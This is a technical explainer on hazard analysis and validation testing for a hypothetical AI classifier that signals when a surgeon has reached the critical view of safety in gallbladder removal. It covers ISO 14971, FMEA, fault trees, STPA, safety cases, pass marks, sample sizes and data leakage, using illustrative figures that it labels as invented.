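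Severity is easy to judge here because a bile duct injury can kill. Probability has two parts: how often the hazardous situation arises, and how often it leads to harm. In an example that again uses invented figures, surgeons reach the view in 100 of 1,000 operations. In 6 of the other 900, the surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct, and in 3 of those 6 the surgeon would notice in time. If the classifier gives a false clearance in 5% of operations without the view, a green mark appears in 0.3 of the 6 on average. The surgeon would otherwise have stopped in half of those 0.3, so if the mark always reassures such a surgeon, it causes 0.15 extra injuries per 1,000 operations. Across the 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year, that would be about 110 extra injuries.

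Testing the classifier on recorded video can supply only the 5%. The other numbers have to come from published injury rates, trials with surgeons or expert judgement, and the team should mark which ones are guesses. Under IEC 62304, manufacturers assign ordinary software a safety class on the assumption that it will fail, so they don't have to estimate how likely failure is. The team can measure a classifier's error rate, though, provided the test operations resemble the real ones.

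The team compares each risk with criteria that the company set beforehand and reduces the risks that are too high. ISO 14971 ranks safer design as the best way to control a risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. To make the design safer, the manufacturer could replace the single mark with a separate display for each of the three conditions. As a protective measure, it could add an automatic switch-off for poor images. Adding a warning to the manual would cost the least but would also be the least effective.

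The team has to verify that each control is in place and works, and check whether it creates a new hazard. For example, a stricter threshold may lead a surgeon who waits for the mark to keep dissecting inflamed tissue for too long. The manufacturer weighs the remaining risk against the benefit, tells users about any significant remaining risk, and keeps checking the risk estimate after release.

### What the machine-learning guides add

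AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), known as AAMI 34971, keeps this procedure and adds problems that arise in machine-learning software. The FDA had already recognised the 2022 report it was based on, according to MedTech Intelligence. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a guide that builds on AAMI 34971.

The additions mostly concern data and people. Training data may be of poor quality or leave out some patients. A network may overfit, that is, learn details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Users may trust the network too much. For the green mark, the team would ask whether the training videos included badly inflamed gallbladders. It would also ask whether surgeons at the training hospital usually moved the camera closer once they had the view, because the network might then have learned to recognise a close-up.

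Few people could answer all of these questions alone, so ISO's final draft calls for a team that covers machine learning, IT, algorithm testing, software validation, usability and clinical workflow. It also advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria while still developing the concept, so that test results can't influence the choice. It distinguishes these criteria from those for acceptable risk. For example, the green mark could meet its 5% criterion and still pose an unacceptable risk if the false clearances happened in operations where they could cause serious harm.

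NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) says the new guide's most practically valuable part is its 15-row table of hazards, event sequences and possible controls. NSF mainly criticizes the guide for naming problems without explaining how to measure them. The guide mentions sample size, the reliability of labels and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance, but develops none of them, so a manufacturer can cite every clause and still have a weak analysis.

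The ISO guide also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF finds it unclear whether this exclusion covers classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt. A manufacturer that built the green mark on such a network would have to decide whether the guide applies and justify the decision.

### Three ways of searching for failures

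In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team works upwards from the components, listing the ways each can fail and the effect of each failure. For example, the camera feed can freeze, the classifier can give too high a score, and the display can fail to clear a mark. Many teams then rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. This can give a serious failure the same score as a minor one. A cut bile duct rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, and so does a flickering icon rated 2, 10 and 5.

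Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding ordinary failures such as a loose cable. But it considers only failures, and one at a time, so it can easily miss an operation in which the classifier's mark is correct when it appears, but the surgeon then moves the camera and clips a different structure.

A fault tree starts with the injury and works down to its causes. The top event here is the surgeon clipping the common bile duct while the mark is green. An AND gate beneath it requires both that the device gives a false clearance and that the surgeon misidentifies the duct. If the two are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, as in the estimate of 0.15 extra injuries.

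They are probably not independent, because the same misleading anatomy can cause both the surgeon and the network to make a mistake. Suppose the false clearance rate is 40% in the 6 operations where the surgeon has the wrong duct, and 4.8% in the other 894. The average is still 5%, but the extra injuries rise eightfold, from 0.15 to 1.2 per 1,000 operations. A fault tree can include a shared cause like this one, but only if the analyst thinks of it. Fault trees also represent timing and order poorly, and they cover only the injuries that the analyst put at the top.

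System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has broken. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) describes its four steps. First, the team defines the losses and hazards. Second, it draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. Third, it identifies control actions that would be unsafe to take, omit or mistime. Fourth, it works out why each unsafe action or omission might happen.

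The third step shows that the green mark could appear without the view, be missing when the view is present, appear too late, or stay on too long. Because the diagram includes the surgeon, the fourth step can reveal causes that involve no malfunction. Hagiwara and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and the opposite, an unreasonable aversion to it.

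STPA produces no probabilities, and it can find only problems that involve what the diagram includes. Hagiwara and colleagues left out data quality and algorithm failures, so their analysis could not have revealed that all the training videos came from one hospital. Some of their constraints are also too vague to test. One requires that the clinician not rely too heavily on the system, which no trial can check until someone defines "too heavily".

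The methods complement one another, and a sensible order for a surgical classifier is to use STPA first to find harmful scenarios, then FMEA to go through the components, and finally a fault tree for the few injuries whose probability determines whether the device is acceptable.

### How context-aware systems fail

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second network that recognises the stage of the operation, so that the mark can appear only while the surgeon is dissecting around the cystic duct. This should prevent some false clearances, but it also adds new ways for the system to fail.

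If the device misidentifies the stage of the operation, it may suppress a correct mark or allow a false one. *SurgStreamer* (Xiang and Heiselman, 2026) describes a system that monitors gallbladder removals for events the user has asked about. On 12 operations held out until the final test, its F1 score was 0.84 for detecting that an instrument had appeared. The score fell to 0.64 when the request applied to only one stage, probably in part because the system then also had to identify the stage correctly.

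Memory makes a system steadier, but it can also carry an error forward in time. In one of the sealed operations, SurgStreamer wrongly detected scissors. When the false detection ended, the system registered the scissors as having just left the picture and gave the alert 42 seconds too early. The user had asked for a single alert, so the system gave no alert when the scissors actually left.

SurgStreamer's stage recogniser treats a return to an earlier stage as unlikely, because such returns are rare in the training operations. This assumption helps on average, but a surgeon may go back to dissection after bleeding, or free the gallbladder from the top down because the area around the ducts is too inflamed to approach first. Surgeons tend to depart from the usual order when an operation is difficult, so the assumption is least reliable in the operations where a bile duct injury is most likely.

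Outputs can arrive late even when the computer is fast. SurgStreamer needs about 10 milliseconds of computing per update, but it waits until an instrument has been visible for two seconds before it gives an alert. If the green mark requires three green seconds in a row, it will also lag behind the view. This delay is mostly a nuisance when the mark comes on late, but it is dangerous when the mark goes off late, because the surgeon may already be looking at something else.

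A missing image is fairly easy to detect, but a frozen one is harder because the classifier still receives a clear, though outdated, image and may keep scoring it highly. Live video always contains some noise, so software can treat a run of identical frames as a fault.

In the last kind of failure, an error in one component causes another to fail. Some systems first identify the surgeon's current gesture and then look for errors typical of it, so their performance depends on both parts (*Think Step by Step*, 2024). Xiang and Heiselman's test on 33 operations from three German hospitals shows how much the first part can matter. The system's rules found every event when given the correct labels for instruments and stages, but the complete system scored 0.231 when it had to read the video itself.

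### What US reports on surgical robots show

The best long record of machine faults in keyhole surgery comes from robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used language-processing software to analyse 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, while US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period. Unlike the later reports on TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery, these reports concern the robots themselves rather than image classifiers.

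Lost or blurred video accounted for 275 reports, of which reporters classed 18 as injuries and none as deaths. The fault interrupted the operation far more often, with surgeons switching to a non-robotic technique in 145 cases and rescheduling in 94. Video problems and system errors together made up 7.4% of all reports but 59% of the switches to another technique. Instruments that moved, stopped or switched on unintentionally appeared in 1,078 reports, which included 52 injuries and 2 deaths.

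These figures are a reason to keep the classifier that draws the green mark separate from the surgeon's own picture, so that a software crash removes only the mark. Separation matters even more if the classifier controls an instrument.

Individual reports show why listing broken parts is not enough. In one case, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The team was not adequately trained for this, and the surgeon operated the camera by hand instead of switching techniques. The operation became very long, the gas that held the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. FMEA would have listed the component but probably missed the rest of the sequence.

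These reports can't provide the probabilities that ISO 14971 requires. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of them, and people are less likely to report their own mistakes than a broken device. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 operations, while hospitals that published their own experience averaged 3 per 100. A team that took its probabilities from the FDA database could set them several times too low.

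### Detecting unsafe events from context

Knowing the context of an operation can also help to catch errors, including the surgeon's. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) reported a first attempt at this on a single bench task, with a small number of trials by non-experts. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) developed it into a monitor that uses data on the robot's movements and no video. One network identifies the current gesture, such as pushing a needle through tissue. The monitor then activates another network, trained only on that gesture, which classifies the movement as safe or unsafe.

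They tested it on 39 recordings of suturing on a bench model, in which they had labelled 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous. They also injected 651 faults into the robot's movements during a simulated task of moving a block, for example by opening the gripper. The faults caused 498 errors.

| Task and monitor | F1 score | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Suturing, without gesture | 0.72 | 221 ms before the error |
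| Suturing, with gesture | 0.76 | 57 ms after |
| Block transfer, without gesture | 0.73 | 457 ms after |
| Block transfer, with gesture | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after |

Context made the monitor more accurate but slower. Its reaction time also varied widely. For suturing with context, the standard deviation was about a second, and the monitor recognised errors in pushing the needle through tissue 2.6 seconds late on average. A warning that late may still prompt a repair but may not prevent a cut.

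*Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026) combined video and movement data with written descriptions of gestures and typical errors. The system scored 0.760 on bench tasks, against 0.700 for an earlier method that used movement data alone. Its score is not directly comparable with the 0.76 from 2020, because the newer system classifies two-second windows and covers an additional task. On video of real operations, without movement data, the newer system scored 0.746.

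That last F1 score calls for caution. The system classified 62% of the windows correctly, and Roodabeh and colleagues estimate that roughly 40% of the windows in this data set contain an error. With that mix, an accuracy of 62% would normally limit F1 to about 0.68, which is below the reported score. The eight test videos may therefore have contained a larger share of errors, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. If 60% of the windows contained an error, a detector that raised an alarm on every window would score 0.75. For comparison, testers should always ask for the score of a detector that gives the same answer every time.

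The system processes a window in about 36 milliseconds, but a surgeon could experience a longer delay. In the experiments, a new window began every 1.2 seconds, so more than a second could pass between an error and the end of the next window.

Serious events are also much rarer in practice than errors in these data sets. Mascagni and colleagues estimate that adverse events occur during about 2% of operations and note that they have no consistent visual appearance. At that rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity per operation would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 operations. For now, such a detector is a poor choice as the only protection against a false clearance.

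### Tying hazards to evidence

A safety case connects the hazards to the test results. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes it as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended operation in a defined environment. Writing the argument down exposes gaps. If the manufacturer claims that false clearances are rare in inflamed gallbladders, a reviewer can check whether a test result supports the claim.

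Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, has six stages. For the green mark, they might look like this:

1. Scoping: the team starts from a safety requirement for the whole system, that the device must not encourage a surgeon to clip before reaching the view.
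2. Safety requirements: it turns this into limits for the classifier, such as a maximum rate of false clearances, with and without smoke.
3. Data: it shows that the training and test videos include the operations where those limits matter most.
4. Learning: it records how it trained the network and why it chose this version.
5. Verification: it tests the network against the limits on operations that the developers have not used.
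6. Deployment: it checks that the network still meets them on the hospital's equipment.

AMLAS generates a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies it to a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. AMLAS also has a limited scope. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that it is for models trained offline on labelled data, and that its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. The green mark's network fits that description, but the risk that surgeons stop looking for themselves belongs in the wider safety case.

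In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive care patients with sepsis. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazardous decisions, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and none of the drugs. They then counted these decisions in 984,269 data points from past patients.

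Clinicians made one of the four hazardous decisions in 21,489 cases (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician recommended one in 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty for each such decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians. For each hazard, they recorded the possible harm, how common the situation was, the change to the model, the new test result and the remaining doubts, so a reviewer can trace the hazard to its evidence.

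The retrained model follows the team's rules more often, but the evidence doesn't show that patients would be safer. The comparison used old records, and no patient received treatment on the model's advice. Some of the rules are also debatable. Clinicians broke the low-pressure rule in 54% of the cases where it applied, often with patients who were otherwise relatively well, so some of those decisions may have been sound. The AI Clinician also learns from rewards and penalties, a kind of training AMLAS wasn't written for. The steps from hazard to test would still work for the green mark, though some doubts would remain, including surgeons' disagreement about the view.

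### Five failures of the green mark

The table below applies the whole procedure to the invented device, including its stage recogniser. Every row has the same severity because the harm is always a bile duct injury. All limits are illustrative.

| Failure | How it could lead to injury | Control | Requirement to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed tissue looks like a completed dissection | The same anatomy misleads the surgeon and the network | Stricter threshold, more such operations in training | False clearances in at most 5% of operations without the view, and in at most 5% of those with acute inflammation, counted separately |
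| Smoke hides a third structure | The network counts two structures and the mark appears | Switch-off when the image is unsuitable | At each tested strength, smoke raises the false clearance rate by no more than 1 percentage point |
| The surgeon returns to dissection after bleeding | The stage recogniser rejects the backward step and the old mark stays on | Reset whenever the view is lost, whatever the stage | In every test recording with such a return, the mark goes out within 2 seconds and needs three new green seconds to reappear |
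| The video feed to the classifier freezes | The mark describes a scene that has changed | Detection of repeated frames, separate feed for the surgeon's screen | After 1 second of identical or missing frames, the mark goes out within another second in all 500 trials, and the surgeon's picture is unaffected |
| The surgeon takes the mark as permission to clip | The surgeon skips the check that would have revealed the error | Training, and a display that shows the three conditions separately | In simulated operations with planted false clearances, surgeons with the device choose the wrong structure no more often than surgeons without it, within a margin fixed beforehand |

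The first row has a separate count because the fault tree showed that injuries could differ eightfold with the same 5% average. Acute inflammation is only a stand-in for misleading anatomy, but testers can identify it before they see the device's output. The last requirement is the hardest to meet by improving the network, because a more accurate device may give surgeons more reason to stop checking.

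A device that passes all five tests can still give some false clearances. The manufacturer has to explain in its risk file why the benefit outweighs the risk they pose, and it needs evidence both that the mark prevents injuries and that it rarely causes them.

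## Setting pass marks and sample sizes before testing

The hazard analysis set a limit of 5% on how often the green mark could give a false clearance in operations without the view. With the same invented figures, that limit would mean up to 0.15 extra bile duct injuries per 1,000 operations. A manufacturer should instead start by deciding how many extra injuries it can tolerate, then calculate the highest false clearance rate that stays within that number. That rate is the acceptance criterion, a pass mark that the team fixes before it runs the test.

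### From tolerable harm to a pass mark

*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) describes how to set pass marks and sample sizes for diagnostic tests in general. Its example is a set of rules for deciding which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 have the infection. Experts wanted the rules to detect 80% to 90% of infections, and the researchers chose 85%, which means about 30 prescriptions per 100 children. The target was also no more than 40 prescriptions in total, down from 60 or more. That leaves 10 for the 65 children without the infection, so specificity has to be about 85%.

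In the invented figures for the green mark, the surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct in 6 of 1,000 operations and would notice in time in 3 of them. In the other 3, the surgeon would cut the wrong duct with or without the mark. A false clearance can therefore cause an extra injury only in the 3 operations where the surgeon would otherwise have stopped, so a false clearance rate of f causes at most 3f extra injuries per 1,000 operations. Suppose the company decides it can tolerate 0.03 extra injuries per 1,000 operations, which would be just over 20 a year if every surgeon in the United States used the device. Then f can be at most 1%, so the earlier limit of 5% was too loose.

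The 1% limit depends on guesses. If, without the device, the surgeon would have stopped in 5 of the 6 operations, a false clearance in any of those 5 could cause an extra injury, and the limit falls to 0.6% (0.03 / 5). The team should therefore use the pessimistic end of each range. Misleading anatomy has a larger effect, because if false clearances are eight times as common in those 6 operations as on average, the average rate must stay below 0.125%. It makes more sense to apply the 1% limit separately to operations with misleading anatomy, or with a stand-in such as acute inflammation, because testers would need about 50,000 ordinary recordings to find 300 in which the surgeon nearly clipped the wrong duct.

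The company may reply that the mark also prevents injuries. If its absence makes a tenth of the surgeons who would otherwise injure the duct stop and look again, the device prevents 0.3 × (1 − f) injuries per 1,000 operations and causes 3f. The two are equal when f is about 9%, so a pass mark of 9% would admit a device that does as much harm as good. The figure of a tenth is also a guess until someone has run trials with surgeons.

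The protocol also needs a minimum sensitivity, because a device that never shows green has no false clearances. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the usual approach, in which sensitivity and specificity each have a minimum and the test succeeds only if both minimums are met.

### Why the confidence limit has to pass

Suppose the limit is 5% and the device gives 4 false clearances in 100 operations without the view. The observed rate of 4% is under the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the limit.

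If a device passes whenever its point estimate is within 5%, devices with a higher true rate will pass fairly often. A device with a true rate of 8% has an 18% chance of giving five or fewer false clearances in 100 operations, and so passing. With only 20 operations, its chance of passing rises to 52%, so a manufacturer gains by testing less. Requiring the upper confidence limit to be below 5% removes that incentive, because a small test produces a wide interval.

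The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also describes conclusions from point estimates as generally unacceptable in the primary analysis, and suggests comparing a confidence limit with a performance goal set in advance. In the sore-throat study, one rule met both minimums on its point estimates, but its confidence intervals extended below them, so the researchers counted it as insufficient. They added that a larger sample might change the result.

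Most researchers don't set pass marks and sample sizes before testing. Korevaar and colleagues cite a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies in which no more than 11% justified their sample size. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke et al., 2025) reviewed 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference and found that only one reported confidence intervals.

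### An earlier device, the average surgeon or an expert panel

A limit derived from harm is absolute, but manufacturers often prefer a comparative one. The FDA draft accepts a clinician, standard care or a validated device with the same intended use as the comparator. It recommends testing the classifier and the comparator on the same patients or data, so that neither gets easier cases.

An earlier device is the simplest comparator because testers can run both on the same recordings. In *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues (2023) ran two versions of GI Genius, among other systems, on videos of 101 colonoscopies. The newer version marked polyps in more of the frames that showed them (68% against 51%) and did so about 0.9 seconds sooner on average. But it also marked more frames wrongly and missed a precancerous polyp that the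 older version had found. Under German and US guidelines, that miss would have delayed the patient's next examination by seven years. A new device therefore has to be at least as good as its predecessor on each kind of error separately. If every new device may be slightly worse than the last, performance could also decline slowly over successive versions.

The average surgeon is a poor standard for judging the green mark. In the video audits, most operations lacked the view, and the surgeon presumably clipped anyway in most of them. If clipping counts as a judgement that the exposure is sufficient, the average surgeon's false clearance rate is close to 100%. This unfairly counts surgeons who know they lack the view and go on for a good reason, but even a much fairer estimate would probably be too lenient as a pass mark, because a device could easily beat it and still be dangerous.

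An expert panel sets a stricter standard, but its majority vote is also the reference label. In 27% of the SAGES training videos where the majority judged the view lacking, one of the three experts disagreed. Measured against the majority vote, each expert therefore gave a false clearance in an average of 9% of those videos. A 1% limit requires the classifier to agree with the majority far more often than the individual experts do, and may be attainable only on videos where the experts are unanimous. The protocol must state how to count disputed videos.

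The limit derived from harm is the best choice for the pass mark. Once an earlier device exists, it is also useful to compare the new one with it, mainly because this can reveal that an update has made something worse.

### Frames, events, operations and patients

The same recordings can produce very different error rates depending on what testers count. A device that gives one output a second, with a specificity of 99% per frame, gives about 36 false outputs in an hour during which the view is never reached (3,600 × 0.01). At that same specificity, the false outputs could be 36 separate one-second flashes, which a rule requiring three green seconds in a row would remove, or one green mark that stays on for 36 seconds while the surgeon decides whether to clip.

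Misleading views tend to persist, so testers should count events, treating each unbroken run of green as one error, whatever its length. Take 100 invented operations of an hour each, none of which reached the view:

| Unit | False clearances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 3,600 of 360,000 | 1% |
| Event | 120 runs of green, 30 seconds long on average | 1.2 per operation |
| Operation | 12 of 100 with at least one | 12% |

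A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the first figure, but a surgeon would care about the other two. Counting patients is nearly the same as counting operations here, because a person has only one gallbladder to remove. In colonoscopy the counts differ, because patients come back for repeat procedures and one patient can have several polyps.

Results for real polyp detectors depend just as much on the unit. The systems that Troya and colleagues compared found 99% to 100% of polyps but marked them in only 51% to 68% of the frames that showed them. A polyp counted as found even if the system marked it in only one frame, which an endoscopist could easily overlook. False positives affected 0.63% to 3.80% of frames, or between 93 and 567 frames per colonoscopy.

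Counting false positives by event reflects what the user experiences better than counting them by frame. *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* describes a study in which an early version of GI Genius gave false positives in under 1% of frames. Endoscopists dismissed over 95% of them without losing time, which left 1.6 relevant ones and less than 10 seconds of extra examination per colonoscopy. But researchers have not agreed on what counts as a false positive event. Some count a wrong box only if it lasts more than one or two seconds, and others use vaguer descriptions, so event rates from different studies are hard to compare.

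The protocol for the green mark therefore has to define an event exactly. It might count any green second before the first clip as a false clearance if the view is lacking, and treat green periods less than two seconds apart as one event. For sensitivity, it might count the mark only if it stays on for three seconds before the surgeon clips. Both definitions make the test harder for the device to pass, as they should when the manufacturer writes them. The team should also count as false clearances any marks that appear too early in operations that reach the view later, which a test limited to operations that never reach the view would miss.

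The operation is the best unit for the pass mark because the harm calculation used rates per operation, and events within one operation are not independent.

### How many operations a test needs

Suppose the team wants to show that the device gives a false clearance in under 1% of operations without the view. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no false clearance in n independent operations would be 0.99ⁿ. The team needs n large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

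n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

So it needs 299 operations in which the surgeon did not reach the view, all without a false clearance. For the looser limit of 5%, 59 would be enough. When n such operations produce no false clearances, the upper limit is about 3/n.

These figures use a one-sided 95% limit. The FDA draft describes two-sided 95% intervals as typical. Those leave 2.5% on each side, which raises the required sample size from 299 to 368. A manufacturer should decide which kind of limit applies before collecting the recordings.

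A test that permits no errors is also hard on good devices. A device with a true rate of 0.2%, five times better than required, has a 45% chance of giving at least one false clearance in 299 operations and so failing. The team can plan a larger test that permits a few:

| False clearances permitted | Operations without the view | Chance that a device with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
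| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

Under all four designs, a device with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The larger designs require more recordings but reduce the risk of rejecting a good device, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to choose a larger one.

Operations without the view are easy to find. If surgeons reach the view in a tenth of operations, about 332 recordings will include 299 without it. Measuring sensitivity requires more recordings. For the sore-throat rules, Korevaar and colleagues calculated that showing a sensitivity above 85%, when the expected value is 92%, requires 179 infected children, or about 511 children in all. Showing the same for the green mark requires 179 operations with the view, or about 1,790 ordinary recordings. The team will probably have to seek out operations with the view. This is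 acceptable for measuring sensitivity as long as the team doesn't choose the ones with the clearest pictures.

Medical imaging studies are often much smaller than this. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks. A confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, for example from 85% to 95%, typically required about 250 independent cases. Halving the width for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, required about 1,000. Results that imprecise can't show whether an error rate is below 1%.

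The method of calculating the interval also matters. André and colleagues found the percentile bootstrap the most reliable method across their settings. It draws thousands of new samples from the test results, with replacement, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. But it fails when there are no errors, because every new sample also contains none and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem and, for zero errors, gives the same result as the calculation above. It tended to be too wide in their simulations, which is safer than too narrow for a claim about injuries.

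### Correcting for clustered frames

Testers who count frames can easily believe they have far more evidence than they do. Suppose they have 100 operations of 1,000 frames each. That makes 100,000 frames, but frames from one operation share a patient, a surgeon and a camera. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are: it is the share of the total variation that lies between operations. The design effect gives the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. With m frames per operation and ρ = 0.3:

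Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7

Effective sample = 100,000 / 300.7 ≈ 333

The 100,000 frames give about as much information as 333 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is about 17 times as wide (the square root of 300.7) as one that ignores the clustering. Labelling 10,000 frames from each operation, a million in all, would still give an effective sample of about 333. Increasing it substantially would require frames from more operations.

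The fact that 333 exceeds 299 does not show that the test is large enough, because the 333 applies to the error rate per frame and the pass mark applies to operations. The test has 100 operations, and even if none of them had a false clearance, the upper limit would be 3%.

Reinke and colleagues measured the effect on real surgical data by comparing an ordinary bootstrap, which treats frames as independent, with one that first resamples whole videos and then frames within them. For outlining instruments in ten operations, the second method gave intervals a little over twice as wide. For recognising actions, such as a grasper retracting the gallbladder, they were 7 to 13 times as wide, depending on the metric. In its draft, the FDA also asks manufacturers to account for correlation within patients and mentions the bootstrap as one way to do it.

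Operations can also be clustered, because one surgeon's dissections resemble one another. If the 299 operations came from about ten surgeons with 30 each, and the intraclass correlation between a surgeon's operations were 0.05, the design effect would be 2.45 and the team would need about 733 operations. The team has to take the correlation from earlier data or assume a cautious value, because it can't estimate the correlation from a test with no false clearances.

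### Choosing metrics that show the dangerous errors

A popular metric can miss the error that matters. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a framework from more than 70 experts, helps users choose suitable metrics based on the medical problem. It was designed for single images. Reinke and colleagues extended the work to surgical video with 92 experts, who agreed on 18 common pitfalls and 124 recommendations.

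When one class is rare, the group advises against relying on metrics that depend on how common each class is, including accuracy, F1 and positive predictive value. Surgeons still need the positive predictive value, so the team should set pass marks for sensitivity and false clearances, then calculate the positive predictive value using the share of operations that reach the view in practice. If the team has added operations with the view to its test set, the positive predictive value measured on that set will not match the value in hospitals.

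Video also needs metrics for timing. Predictions that flicker between right and wrong can score higher on accuracy than steadier ones that a surgeon would find easier to use. A tolerance window can also hide the size of an error. If an output counts as correct within five seconds of the true moment, a miss by six seconds and a miss by ten minutes are both simply scored as wrong. For the green mark, the team should report how long each false clearance lasts and how long the mark stays on after the view is lost. Reinke and colleagues reviewed papers for this and found that 77% assessed nothing specific to time.

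High averages can also hide bad results in difficult conditions. The group reanalysed seven algorithms that outline surgical instruments, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted and true outlines overlap. The overall scores looked stable, but in frames where instruments crossed, the median score fell by 0.34, and for one algorithm by 0.52. When the group averaged the results of a related contest with ten algorithms in several ways, such as by frame, video or stage of surgery, the winner changed in 80% of the rankings. Averaging within each operation first at least stops long operations from dominating the result.

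The experts recommend that some failures rule out deployment whatever the overall score. For example, a classifier could be rejected if the green mark was on at the moment of clipping in any test recording that ended in a bile duct injury.

### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

All these choices let a manufacturer pick the most flattering result afterwards. The FDA draft therefore recommends finalising the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan before the validation study begins, even if the recordings already exist. The plan should include the main outcomes, the pass marks and their clinical justification, the sample size calculation, the subgroups and a correction for testing several hypotheses. For the green mark, it should also state how to count operations in which the device switched itself off.

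The draft also says that developers should have no access to the test data and that the experts who label the videos should not see the device's output. The manufacturer should not adjust the model in response to the test results. The test report should identify the protocol version and justify any repeated test or departure from the plan. The submission should explain any difference between the version tested and the version released.

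Suppose a team has ten versions of the classifier, each with an actual false clearance rate of 1%, and tests each on its own set of 299 operations. The chance that at least one version passes is 40%. If all ten use the same recordings, the chance is lower because their errors overlap, but a team that keeps adjusting the model to those recordings will also start to overfit it to them.

Extending a test has a similar effect. Suppose a device gives one false clearance in 299 operations, where none is permitted, and the team then decides to continue to 473, where one is permitted. Each limit is valid for a test planned that way from the start, but using one after the other raises the chance of passing a device with a true false-clearance rate of 1% from 5% to 7.6%. A protocol can allow for a second stage, but it has to set stricter limits to offset the extra chance of passing.

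Untouched test data are far from standard in research. In 37% of the 2023 papers, Reinke and colleagues could not tell whether the test set had been kept untouched, and in a simpler check of 89 papers from 2025, the figure was 74%. If a device fails, the manufacturer can retrain it, but the old test recordings then become development data, and the next test needs at least 299 new operations.

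## Testing at hospitals and on patients the model has not seen

A test on 299 new operations can still mislead if they all come from the hospital that supplied the training videos. The network may do well because it has learned that hospital's camera, surgeons' habits or usual patients. External validation removes this advantage by testing the network on patients from institutions that supplied no training data. The strength of the evidence depends on which operations the team included, who labelled them and how many hospitals took part.

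### Keeping the test recordings separate

If a team pools all its frames and splits them at random, frames one second apart end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can then score well by recognising operations it has already seen. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during development. Splitting by patient prevents it. Splitting by video file is less safe, because a recorder may save one long operation as several files. Splitting by hospital is stricter still. The FDA draft recommends that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data.

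Leakage can also happen during pretraining, when developers train a network on a large collection of other images before adapting it to the task. One team in the SAGES challenge pretrained its network on a collection that included 680 hours of surgical video from YouTube, according to Alapatt and colleagues. A surgeon who contributes a recording to a test set may have posted the same operation online years earlier. A manufacturer that builds on another developer's pretrained network often can't list all of its training images. The simplest remedy is to test on operations that took place after training ended.

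Even careful teams can find some leaks hard to spot. Xiang and colleagues trained one network on the outputs of earlier networks, some of which had trained on videos that the team later used to set the threshold. They noticed this only after seeing the test results, and they treat that network's advantage as exploratory.

Testers must also keep developers from seeing the test recordings. In the SAGES challenge, teams submitted finished software to a platform that ran it on hidden videos. Xiang and colleagues used the same 300 videos later, when anyone could download the labels. They first computed digital fingerprints of 34 files containing their protocol, code, models and thresholds, so that any later change would show, but no outside party recorded the date. A manufacturer can offer stronger proof by having an independent organisation hold the recordings, run the frozen software and report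 the result.

### Including difficult and abandoned operations

The safest way to choose operations is to take every one a hospital performed in a fixed period and explain each exclusion. Kirtac, Aydin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Surgical Phase Recognition*, gathering all 384 available videos of gallbladder removal at the university hospital in Bern from January 2014 to May 2019, including emergencies and teaching cases. They compared these videos with Cholec80, the usual benchmark.

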